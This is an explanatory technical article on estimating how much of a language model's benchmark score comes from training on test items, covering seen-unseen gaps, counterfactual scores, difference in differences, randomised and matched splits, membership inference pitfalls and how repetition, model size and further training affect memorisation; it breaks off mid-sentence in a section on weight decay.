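# Comparing language models on seen and unseen benchmark items with matched training exposure

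## What does a gap between seen and unseen items measure?

Researchers use seen-unseen comparisons to study how much of a language model's test score comes from having trained on the test. They deliberately put some items from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, in the model's training data (the seen items) and keep others out (the unseen items). The seen-unseen gap is the model's score on the seen items minus its score on the unseen items. Several things besides memorisation can produce a positive gap, although researchers often read one as memorisation. Even when memorisation is present, its size can differ a good deal from the size of the gap.

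### Training, loss and scoring

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training begins with random parameters, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour, and works through a large body of text in small batches. After each batch an optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, shifts them slightly so that the tokens which actually followed become more probable. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one such step as

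θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, Bₜ for the batch, η for the learning rate (which scales the step) and L for the loss. The symbol ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Recent models typically make a single pass over their training text, so a passage that occurs once in the data contributes to one update.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 0.11 for 0.9, and zero for 1. The standard training loss, as written in *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026), adds up these values over each sequence and averages the totals over the training sequences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally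 likely tokens. Either loss or perplexity can be used to score a test item, and lower values mean better prediction.

Multiple-choice benchmarks usually rely on the same probabilities. The evaluator gives the model a question, compares the probabilities of the candidate answers, and marks the item right if the correct choice has the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of items marked right, and with four choices, guessing yields 25%. Generative benchmarks are more demanding because the model has to write the whole answer, which can run to thousands of tokens.

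In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) use "test set contamination" to mean the inclusion of benchmarks in the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The term describes the data rather than the model, which may not have memorised the benchmark items it was trained on. They pretrained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With up to about ten copies, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, performance fell back to the uncontaminated level.

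### Two possible scores for every item

The memorisation effect makes this idea exact. Let Yᵢ(1) be the score on item i of a model whose training data included the item, and Yᵢ(0) the score that the model would have had if its training had been the same in every other respect but had left the item out. The memorisation effect for item i is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If the model would have answered an item correctly whether or not it had trained on the item, the effect of training on it is 0, even if the model can recite the question and answer word for word. If the model answers correctly only because it trained on the item, the effect is 1.

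A single training run gives only one of an item's two scores, Yᵢ(1) if the item was seen and Yᵢ(0) if it was unseen. The other score would come from a different run, which never took place. Lesci and colleagues connect this with the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every method for measuring memorisation estimates the missing score in some way.

The most direct remedy is to train many models on different random subsets of the data. For any example, some of these models will have trained on it and others will not, so there is no need to retrain a model for each example. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation as the difference in expected performance between the two groups. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates that definition and specifies that the expectation is over both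 the random choice of subsets and the randomness of training. Both groups learn from the same kind of data, so whatever they learn about the example from the rest of the data cancels out, as *TRAP* (2026) points out. One pair of models, each trained on a random half of the data, gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one, because it depends on a single split and two training runs. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but Lesci and colleagues note that the result then describes an architecture and its training procedure rather than any particular model.

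A simpler remedy is to assume that the missing score is zero. Lesci and colleagues show that tests of verbatim extraction, in which a model continues a passage from its opening words, implicitly rely on this assumption. It may be reasonable for a long, intricate passage that no model would produce by accident. For short or simple text, it mixes memorisation with how easy the text is to predict. The assumption is plainly wrong on a four-choice benchmark, where guessing alone scores 25%.

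Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, built an experiment in which every item has both a seen and an unseen score. Each of 2,048 invented programming tasks offers four candidate values, and a private association that nobody could work out from the task determines which is right. For each combination of base model and programming domain, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. One adapter learned the associations for half the tasks, the other learned the rest, and both then attempted all the tasks. Without exposure, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With exposure, it rose by between 3.22 percentage points (Mistral 7B on database queries) and 10.66 (Gemma 4 31B on the same queries). Task difficulty cannot explain the rise, because the same tasks were scored with and without exposure.

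Unlike the gains on MATH, Singh's gains also persisted when the items were paraphrased, so a memorisation effect, defined as Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), need not depend on exact wording. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. Each adapter also learned hundreds of associations together, so the estimate is the effect of training on the whole set, which may differ from the effect of training on one item alone.

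### What the gap contains

Most experiments have one model and two different sets of items. To see what their gap contains, add and subtract the score that the seen items would have had without exposure:

gap = [average Y(1) on seen items − average Y(0) on seen items] + [average Y(0) on seen items − average Y(0) on unseen items]

The first bracketed term is the average memorisation effect on the seen items. The second is the baseline difference, the amount by which the two sets would have differed anyway. The equation holds without any assumption, but both terms use the average of Y(0) on the seen items, which the run does not provide.

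In a hypothetical benchmark with 100 seen and 100 unseen items, a model answers 70% of the seen items and 60% of the unseen items correctly, a gap of 10 points. A clean model, trained in the same way but without the seen items, scores 64% on the seen items and 60% on the unseen ones. Four of the 10 points therefore come from the seen items being easier, and the other 6 come from memorisation. The gap can also understate memorisation. If the clean model had scored 56% on the seen items, the same 6-point effect would have brought the first model's score to 62%, and the gap would have been only 2 points.

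Outside controlled experiments, there is little reason to expect seen and unseen items to be equal at baseline. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that in observational studies of large models it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorised because it is simple or because the training data repeated it. They therefore trained models in pairs, one without inserted texts and one with them. They randomly assigned the number of times each text was repeated, from 0 to 256, which makes the baseline difference zero on average.

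In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used these pairs to simulate 500-item tests in which 30% of the items were contaminated. They treated a test score as "part true performance, part contamination". When the contaminated items were chosen at random, discarding them recovered the clean score. But discarding them introduced a selection bias when they were the hard items, because the remaining items were too easy to represent the whole test.

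The clean model's score on an item can replace the missing score only if training on the other inserted items doesn't affect that item's score. If it does, there is spillover, which the gap between seen and unseen items can hide completely. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. A benchmark score can therefore be heavily inflated even when the gap is close to zero.

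### Three questions about the same numbers

Two scores from a single run are enough to describe whether a model does better on seen items than on unseen ones. Whether exposure caused the difference is a causal question, and answering it requires an estimate of how the model would have scored on the seen items without exposure. Researchers also ask whether a change in training made the memorisation effect larger. The change might be a bigger model, a longer run or, as in Memory Dial, a loss function that pushes the model harder to fit the same items. Answering this question requires at least two training settings, because a large gap in one setting doesn't show whether the change increased the effect.

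The usual tool for comparing settings is the difference in differences. With settings A and B it is

(seen score in B − seen score in A) − (unseen score in B − unseen score in A)

which is the same as the gap in B minus the gap in A. Each gap is a memorisation effect plus a baseline difference, so a baseline difference that stays constant drops out. In the table, setting A is the invented example from above and setting B is a changed version of its training.

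| Accuracy (%) | Setting A | Setting B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Unseen items | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Seen-unseen gap | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Seen items, had training left them out | 64 | 66 | +2 |

The difference in differences is 8 − 2 = 6 points. The bottom row confirms this, because the memorisation effect grew by the same amount, from 70 − 64 = 6 points to 78 − 66 = 12. In a real experiment, the values in that row would be available only from clean models.

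The calculation assumes that scores on both sets would have changed by the same amount without exposure. Econometricians call this assumption parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines it formally: the expected change without treatment is the same in each group. Suppose that setting B helps with easy items in general, and that the score on seen items would have risen from 64% to 69% without exposure. The effect of exposure in B is then 78 − 69 = 9 points, which is 3 points larger than in A. The formula still gives an increase of 6 points, and the four observed scores don't reveal the error.

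The assumption is weaker than requiring equal sets. Lesci and colleagues, who compare a model's checkpoints before and after it trains on a batch, stress that the two groups may differ in difficulty as long as they would have improved by the same amount without that training. In their application, the model has not yet trained on the batch at the earlier checkpoint, so the result is the memorisation effect. When both settings include exposure, the result is only the change in that effect.

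Setting A can also be a clean model. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) continued training a small open model, Pythia-160m, with 200 items from the reading benchmark SQuAD mixed in four times each, and held out 200 others. They repeated this with five seeds (the numbers that fix an experiment's random choices), each with a matching clean run. They measured the loss on each item, on a scale standardised by the clean model, and found a contrast of 1.01 for items inserted word for word. When they inserted only the answers, the raw gap was 0.19, but the clean runs had about the same gap, so the contrast was −0.01, give or take 0.07. Without the clean runs, exposure would have seemed a natural explanation for the 0.19 gap.

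### Reading benchmark scores

Published scores raise the same problem, with less information available. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks drawn from public code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure in training. For some tasks, all the frontier models tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem statement. This is good evidence of contamination, but without matching models that lacked the exposure, it doesn't show how many points exposure added to the best score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Of 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, 59.4% also had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement,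 then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### What a design has to control

Five things can distort a seen-unseen comparison:

- **Items.** Any difference in difficulty or format between the two sets goes straight into the baseline difference. Small sets add chance: with 100 items on each side, as in the invented example, the standard error of the gap is nearly 7 points.
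- **Exposure.** The memorisation effect depends on how often and when the model trained on an item, and among how much other text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that models can forget inserted texts that they do not meet again. Two models with different exposure can differ in their gaps for that reason alone.
- **Optimisation.** A change meant to strengthen memorisation may also alter the size of the parameter updates, and with it how well the model learns everything else.
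- **Measure.** In the MATH experiment, a single copy of the test set lowered the loss on the reference solutions markedly while the share of problems solved hardly moved. Parallel trends can likewise hold for accuracy and fail for loss.
- **Seeds.** A gap from one run includes the accidents of that run's starting parameters and data order. Only repeated runs show how large those accidents are.

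## How should items be divided into seen and unseen sets?

A researcher who controls the training run can choose at random which items the model sees. A researcher studying a model that is already trained has to use the split that the training data happened to create, and the two sets then often differ in ways unrelated to memorisation.

### Random assignment

If every item in a benchmark has the same chance of landing in the seen set, an item's difficulty, wording, age and other properties cannot influence where it goes, even if nobody measured them. The average of Y(0), the score without exposure, then has the same expected value in both sets, so the baseline difference is zero on average over all possible splits. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, states the requirement as a guessing test: if the model had trained on none of the items, an analyst who read an item's text could do no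 better than chance at naming its set. Of the constructions Braun considers, only random injection before training meets the requirement exactly. Random assignment can also determine how often the model sees each item, as when Wei and colleagues randomised the number of copies in Hubble.

In an early experiment, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, randomly split the test sets of text-classification benchmarks and pretrained BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with one part of a test set. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and compared its accuracy on the two parts. They used models pretrained without any test items to estimate the gap that the split alone would produce. When the pretraining text included 200 copies of the seen items from SST-5, a sentiment benchmark, the accuracy gap reached almost 40 points. Before fine-tuning,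 they also measured how much better the model recalled the labels of seen items than those of unseen items. Better recall did not guarantee higher accuracy, and in one setting the recall gap was 15 points while the accuracy gap was less than one.

When one model trains on all the seen items together, training on one item can change the score on another. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore likens the design to a randomised trial whose participants affect one another. Choosing the seen items at random still prevents any bias in which items the model saw.

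A single random split can still be uneven. Suppose a clean model would answer 120 of a benchmark's 200 items correctly. Each half would contain 60 of those items on average, but about one split in five would put at least 65 in one half and at most 55 in the other. That is a baseline difference of at least 10 points, which could hide Singh's memorisation effects of about 3 to 11 points. With 20,000 items, the typical imbalance is below one point.

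### Strata and matched pairs

Stratifying removes the imbalances that a researcher can foresee. The researcher sorts the items into strata, which are groups of items that are alike on the properties that matter, and then draws half of each stratum at random. In the example, the clean model gets 120 items right and 80 wrong, so drawing separately from these two groups puts exactly 60 items from the first and 40 from the second in each half. The random draw within each stratum still balances the other properties on average.

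The most obvious property to stratify by is an item's benchmark or source, since benchmarks differ in subject, format and difficulty. Within a benchmark, difficulty matters most. Difficulty must be measured with a clean model, one that has not trained on the items, because the score of a model that has trained on them already includes the effect under study. The clean model's loss on the correct answer ranks items more finely than whether it answered correctly. Averaging over several clean models is better still, because some of any one model's mistakes are due to chance.

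Length affects the loss directly, because a loss summed over tokens grows with the text and an average over a short text is noisy. The answer label matters on multiple-choice tests. If A is the right answer to 40% of the seen items and 25% of the unseen ones, a model that learns to favour A will gain more on the seen items without remembering any of them.

Stratifying on all these properties at once produces many small strata. Five benchmarks, four levels of difficulty, three of length and four answer labels make 240 strata, so a pool of 2,000 items from all five benchmarks would leave about eight in each. With that many strata, it is simpler to form matched pairs and randomly assign one item from each pair to the seen set and the other to the unseen set.

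Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, divided documents, rather than test questions, into seen and unseen sets. They grouped candidates by source and length, sorted each group by how well an earlier checkpoint predicted the text, and paired neighbours in the ranking. A coin toss then decided which document in each of the 7,814 pairs went into the training data. The researchers repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of base training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their clean model came from the institute's own run of that stage, which used the same seed and otherwise identical data.

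Their main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that it saw at most once. Compared with the clean run, the average log-likelihood per token rose by 0.0221 more for the inserted document than for its partner, and the inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs. Documents that the model never saw also became more probable, especially arXiv papers, which supplied most of the inserted text. Without the partners, the estimated effect would therefore have been about twice as large. Mixing sources was even more misleading. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the papers were wrongly identified as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

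A difference in text format can spoil a randomised design. In one group of pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as text made from LaTeX source files but scored the held-out partners as text extracted from PDFs. The clean model had trained on neither, yet its scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 means no separation.) When the researchers rescored both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to 0.47 or 0.48. If a clean model's scores separate the two sets in any seen-unseen split by more than chance allows, the split needs repair before anyone interprets a gap.

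### The crossed design

Even well-matched sets contain different items, so the crossed design uses every item as both seen and unseen. The researcher divides the benchmark into sets A and B, then adds A to the training data of half the runs and B to that of the other half. Every item then has one score from the runs that trained on it and another from the runs that didn't. Singh's pairs of adapters followed this plan.

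In the invented results below, each set has 100 items, and A is 6 points easier than B.

| Accuracy (%) | Set A | Set B | Seen-unseen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run trained on A | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| Run trained on B | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Effect of exposure | 10 | 6 | |

The gap between the seen and unseen sets is 16 points in the first run and zero in the second, so either run alone would give a misleading estimate of memorisation. Comparing each set's score when seen with its score when unseen gives a gain of 74 − 64 = 10 points for A and 64 − 58 = 6 points for B, an average of 8. The two gaps also average 8, because set A's 6-point advantage raises the first gap and lowers the second by the same amount.

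The design also allows item-by-item comparison. Suppose that, of the 200 items, the models answer 110 correctly in both roles and 50 in neither. They answer 28 correctly only when they have trained on the item, and 12 only when they haven't. The memorisation effect is (28 − 12)/200, again 8 points. The 160 items with the same result in both roles cancel out, which makes the estimate more precise than a comparison of two separate sets of 200. Two runs also differ by chance, as the 12 items that went the other way illustrate. One pair of runs can therefore give a reasonable average, but it can't show that the model memorised any particular item.

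The two runs of a crossed pair should share their initial weights and the order of their other data, and the items of B should take the places in the training data that the items of A held. Drawing a new division for each pair keeps the result from depending on one split. It also helps to add a clean run, trained on neither set, because a crossed pair alone can't measure spillover that lifts all items equally. The unexposed score on A comes from a model that trained on B, so that spillover drops out of the comparison.

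### Near-duplicates across the split

A benchmark may contain the same question twice in slightly different words. Randomly splitting the benchmark in half separates such a pair about half the time, and the model then trains on a close copy of an item that counts as unseen. This raises the unseen score and makes the memorisation effect look smaller. The researcher can delete one copy or assign both to the same set.

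Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found duplicates within all seven benchmarks they used in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, and also between benchmarks. PiQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door". A question about a toy boat in ARC-Easy and a shorter one in MMLU both depend on the fact that waves transfer energy.

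Bordt and colleagues compared the correct versions of all the questions by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They divided the distance by length, treated any pair below a threshold as duplicates, and deleted one of the two at random. The filter removed 67,902 of the 122,471 questions as duplicates within a benchmark and another 49 as duplicates across benchmarks, or 55% in all. The share removed ranged from 13% of BoolQ to 89% of Social-IQa. Most of the deleted Social-IQa questions were probably not duplicates, since Bordt and colleagues say they had to filter this benchmark very aggressively to catch all the real ones. About 54,500 questions remained, but the pool for the experiments held only about 44,000. The difference is explained by the weights they give for each benchmark, which imply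 that only about 8,000 of the 18,454 remaining WinoGrande questions went into the pool.

To check the filter, they trained one heavily contaminated model, which scored over 97% on its seen questions, and one model with no contamination. On 10,000 questions that neither model had seen, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 point. If many near-duplicates had slipped through, the contaminated model should have done clearly better. A leak could still have raised its score by a point or so, but that is small compared with the rise of more than 50 points on the seen questions. The check used only one model of each kind, and if contamination lowered accuracy on unseen questions, that could have offset a small leak.

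String matching finds copies that share most of their characters, but it misses thoroughly reworded or translated questions. The comparison of held-out scores is therefore worth running even after a strict filter.

### Splits found after training

Most models are already trained when someone wants to study them, and their builders rarely held out test items at random. Researchers in membership inference, who try to tell from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data, have worked on this problem the longest. They call the seen texts members and the unseen ones non-members. For existing models, they assembled both sets after training. If they could tell the sets apart, they often took this as evidence that the model retained traces of its training texts.

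*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such collections with "blind" classifiers, which use the texts but not the model. The blind classifiers beat the best published method on all eight. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. With each method set to wrongly flag 5% of non-members, the best published method identified 43.2% of members, a rule that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

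Narrowing the gap between dates helps less than one might expect. In another collection, which contained arXiv papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a large computer-vision conference's template. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and the conference's deadline was that month. As Das and colleagues recount, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, moved the non-members further from the training cutoff in steps, and the attacks seemed to improve as the gap grew.

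Knowing for certain which texts a model saw doesn't make the seen and unseen sets comparable. One collection took its members from a known list of Project Gutenberg books and its non-members from books added to the site later, all first published between 1850 and 1910. By the time it added the later books, the site had changed the preface it attaches to each book, including a link whose ending went from ".htm" to ".html". Using such details, a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, identified 55.1% of members while flagging 1% of non-members, compared with 18.8% for the best published method. It still identified 16.6% using only the text of the books.

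An analyst can make the same mistake when comparing old benchmark questions with newly written ones. GSM1k is a set of arithmetic problems commissioned to resemble the older GSM8K. To make the comparison fair, its makers matched the two sets on how often people solve the problems, how many steps they need and how large the answers are. Braun still counts the sets as only approximately exchangeable, since they may differ in ways the matching missed.

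A third way to divide items is by text overlap. An analyst searches the training data for each benchmark item and counts the item as seen if a long enough run of words matches. Braun notes that published analyses have required matches of different lengths and can't be compared directly, and that the search misses paraphrased items. Filtering the unseen set by overlap also introduces bias. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two near-identical rare documents. If both fall into the training set, deduplication removes one, but both remain if they fall into the validation set and the filter checks validation texts only against the training set. The two sets then contain different proportions of repeated text, even though the original split was random. Wang and colleagues report that in *SoK* (2024) a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on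 sets filtered this way. Deduplicating the whole pool before splitting it avoids this bias.

Recent work offers three better ways to split items for a finished model. The most convincing uses the random order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, so at a checkpoint partway through training, chance has decided which texts the model has already seen and which come later. Wang and colleagues built such a split for Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and data order. Their blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 in AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They then ran published attacks on the models, and none did significantly better than chance.

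A second approach searches for matching texts. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) selected members that resembled the available non-members in date, length and word frequencies. Where the developers had kept only texts above a quality threshold, it took members from just above the threshold and non-members from just below. A blind classifier averaged 0.50 on the matched sets. Deliberately mismatching the sets shifted the attacks' AUC by up to 0.42. Four kinds of training data were excluded because they lacked suitable members or non-members. Texts with matched vocabulary can still differ in difficulty. One standard attack averaged 0.66 on these sets and 0.53 on the difficulty-matched pairs of Banaei and colleagues, although the two studies also used different texts and models.

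The third approach reweights the unseen items. Even and colleagues train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an item with features x belongs to the seen set, and give each unseen item the weight π(x)/(1 − π(x)). An unseen item with an estimated probability of 80% gets a weight of 4, and one with 20% gets a weight of 0.25. They tested this on a small model fine-tuned on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. With titles from Trump's second administration as the unseen set, the AUC was above 0.95. Reweighting lowered it to about 0.6, close to the result with randomly held-out Biden titles.

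Weighting the unseen items works only if every kind of seen item also occurs among them (overlap). If the classifier gives an unseen item a probability π(x) of 0.99 of being seen, that item counts 99 times and can dominate the result. A split by date such as WikiMIA comes close to violating overlap, because word counts alone identify nearly all the seen items. The classifier's features must also capture whatever makes the seen items easier, and no test can confirm that they do.

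### When nothing was randomised

Difference in differences can serve as a fallback when scores exist from before and after the exposure. Lesci and colleagues start from a simpler estimator, which takes the average score of a training batch at some checkpoint and subtracts the average score of validation texts at the same checkpoint. This is unbiased if both groups come from the same distribution, but it can fail if, for example, the developers deduplicated only the training data. Their second estimator also uses the scores from just before the model trained on the batch:

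[Ȳ(g, c) − Ȳ(g, g−1)] − [Ȳ(∞, c) − Ȳ(∞, g−1)]

Here Ȳ is an average score. Its first argument identifies the texts, where g means the batch the model trained on at step g and ∞ means validation texts it never trained on. Its second argument is the checkpoint used to compute the score, which is either c (at or after step g) or g−1 (just before step g).

Suppose the average log-likelihood of the batch rises from −4,700 to −4,640, while that of the validation texts rises from −4,850 to −4,815. The batch has gained 60 and the validation texts 35, so the estimated memorisation effect is 25. The simpler estimator would have given 175, but 150 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch.

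Besides parallel trends, the estimate assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Near-duplicates can undermine this assumption. If the model has already trained on a close copy of a text, the "before" score includes some memorisation, and the estimate captures only what the later exposure added. Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data partly to reduce such problems.

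These models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The researchers grouped the batches between consecutive checkpoints and sampled 100 sequences from each group, 14,300 in total. They scored these and 2,000 validation sequences at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the data. Because this yields thousands of estimates, they used confidence intervals that hold jointly for all of them.

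Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest showed no lasting effect. Training on a batch had a larger immediate effect early in training and when the learning rate was higher. Much of this effect faded over about the next 25,000 steps, then levelled off. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the most recently trained groups showed the largest. The pattern was consistent enough across model sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model could be used to predict those from the 12-billion-parameter model.

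To apply the method to a benchmark, the analyst needs to know when each contaminated item appeared in training and needs checkpoints from before and after that point, which developers seldom publish. An item that appears on dozens of web pages may have no usable checkpoint from before its first exposure. Where earlier checkpoints exist, the analyst can see whether the two sets followed the same trend before exposure. If they were already diverging, there is little reason to assume parallel trends afterwards. In the randomised pairs of Banaei and colleagues, the difference at the last checkpoint before insertion was within 0.0011 of zero in every period of training.

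## What has to be equal for training exposure to be matched?

Two models have matched exposure when the same benchmark items appear in their training data equally often, at the same points in training, and in the same form. Matching the number of copies is not enough. Four copies of a question can add several points to a model's score on it after a short training run and nothing after a long one, and copies near the start of training usually have less effect than copies near the end. A researcher who wants to match exposure therefore has to record the length of every run and the number, timing, and form of the copies in it.

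### An account of exposure

Suppose that a run processes T tokens in total, that a share p of them comes from the seen items, and that there are N such items with an average length of ℓ tokens. The expected number of repetitions per item is then

r = pT / (Nℓ)

Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 774 million parameters on 15.5 billion tokens. By their figures, one copy each of 10,000 benchmark questions comes to about 0.5 million tokens (50 per question), or roughly 0.003% of the training data. If the run were twice as long, the model would have to see each question twice to keep that share the same, and keeping one copy would halve the share. A researcher who changes the length of training can therefore hold either the repetitions or the share constant, but not both.

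For a fixed data set, it is easier to count copies. If an item has c copies in a shuffled data set of D tokens, a run of T training tokens repeats it an expected cT/D times. Stopping halfway through the data therefore gives c/2 repetitions on average, and two full passes give 2c.

Both formulas give the average exposure per item. If the training program draws items at random, with an average of four draws each, about 2% of the items are never drawn and about 5% are drawn eight times or more. The analysis would still count the items that were never drawn as seen. Inserting an exact number of copies of each item avoids this problem, as does logging what the model received.

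A researcher can fill in the table below for each run. The last two columns give the entries for two Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues trained with the same inserted texts but different amounts of ordinary text.

| Part of exposure | What to record | Hubble, shorter run | Hubble, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions per item | Planned and actual copies | 0 to 256 | 0 to 256 |
| Total training | Tokens and steps | 100 billion; 48,000 | 500 billion; 238,500 |
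| Share | Inserted tokens ÷ all tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Position | Where in training the copies fall | Throughout | Throughout |
| Spacing | Average distance between copies (here for 256 copies) | 0.4 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| Wording | Identical copies or variants | Identical | Identical |
| Room for the text | Replaces other text or adds to it | Replaces | Replaces |

The two runs have the same number of repetitions and the same wording but differ in total training, and therefore in the items' share of training and the spacing between repetitions. Any difference in memorisation between the runs is the joint effect of these three differences. In a sweep that varies something else, such as memorisation pressure, every row should be the same for every run.

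Averages for a whole run can hide differences between items, so a record for each item is also useful. Shihab and colleagues recommend storing each item's exposure count, its position in the stream of training text, the form in which it appeared, its group of near-duplicates, and the run and seed.

### Repetitions and model size

Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text. They divided their filtered pool of benchmark questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted the other groups at random positions in the training data, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times in the exact wording of the test. The paper lists one repetition level as 36 in its method description and as 32 in its results.

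The models whose accuracies appear below were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule, a guideline for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Accuracy (%) | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 (or 36) copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
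| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

With four copies of each repeated question in training, the smallest model scored 6 points higher on repeated questions than on held-out ones, and the largest scored 16 points higher. At 144 copies, the gap was 54 points for the smallest model and 43 for the largest. Both scored about 95% on the repeated questions. The largest model's gap was smaller because it answered more of the held-out questions correctly, so the smaller gap does not mean that it memorised less.

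Larger models in this table also trained on more text. When the models all trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the effect of size was clearer. Four copies produced a gap of 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. Bordt and colleagues did not test single copies in the main experiments because preliminary runs had shown differences of only one or two points, within the margin of error.

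Hubble covers lower and higher doses. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and measured how well its loss separated seen from unseen questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The AUC was 0.50 for questions inserted once, 0.52 for 4 copies, 0.58 for 16, 0.75 for 64 and 1.00 for 256. For a larger clean model, the AUC on the same groups of questions was between 0.46 and 0.51, so the groups themselves differed little.

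### What the model reads afterwards

Further training can erase these effects. Bordt and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed and trained the 124-million-parameter model on more and more text. With 12 copies spread evenly through training, the gap was 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and too small to distinguish from zero at 15 times that amount. The gap did not shrink steadily, since it was only 15 points at the Chinchilla amount itself (see the table above).

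In that experiment, lengthening the run also spread the copies further apart. To separate the two changes, Bordt and colleagues confined the copies to one stretch of training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then continued with clean text. The difference in loss between inserted and held-out questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then shrank. After another 2.5 billion tokens, accuracy was still higher on every group of inserted questions than on the held-out questions. After another 12.5 billion, it was no longer higher on any group, even the questions with 144 copies.

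The continued training had to use fresh text. When the researchers cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the difference in loss levelled off above zero. Descriptions of training exposure should therefore include whether the surrounding text was new or repeated. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for problems that require a written solution. Longer training on fresh data lowered the loss on the test problems for clean models but raised it for contaminated ones.

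Bordt and colleagues also resumed training the open model OLMo-7B from an intermediate checkpoint and inserted four copies of every question from four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared. On two benchmarks the model was no longer measurably better than before the insertion, and on the other two it kept an advantage of about 2 points. A model with 1 billion parameters forgot along almost the same curve after adjusting for size. The larger model needed 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of their parameter counts. If this holds more widely, training two models of different sizes on the same number of further tokens doesn't give them the same opportunity to forget.

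### Weight decay

Part of this forgetting comes from a setting of the optimiser. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step before applying the new update. The amount depends on the learning rate η and on a constant λ called weight decay. By step t, the direct contribution of an update made at step s has shrunk to the fraction

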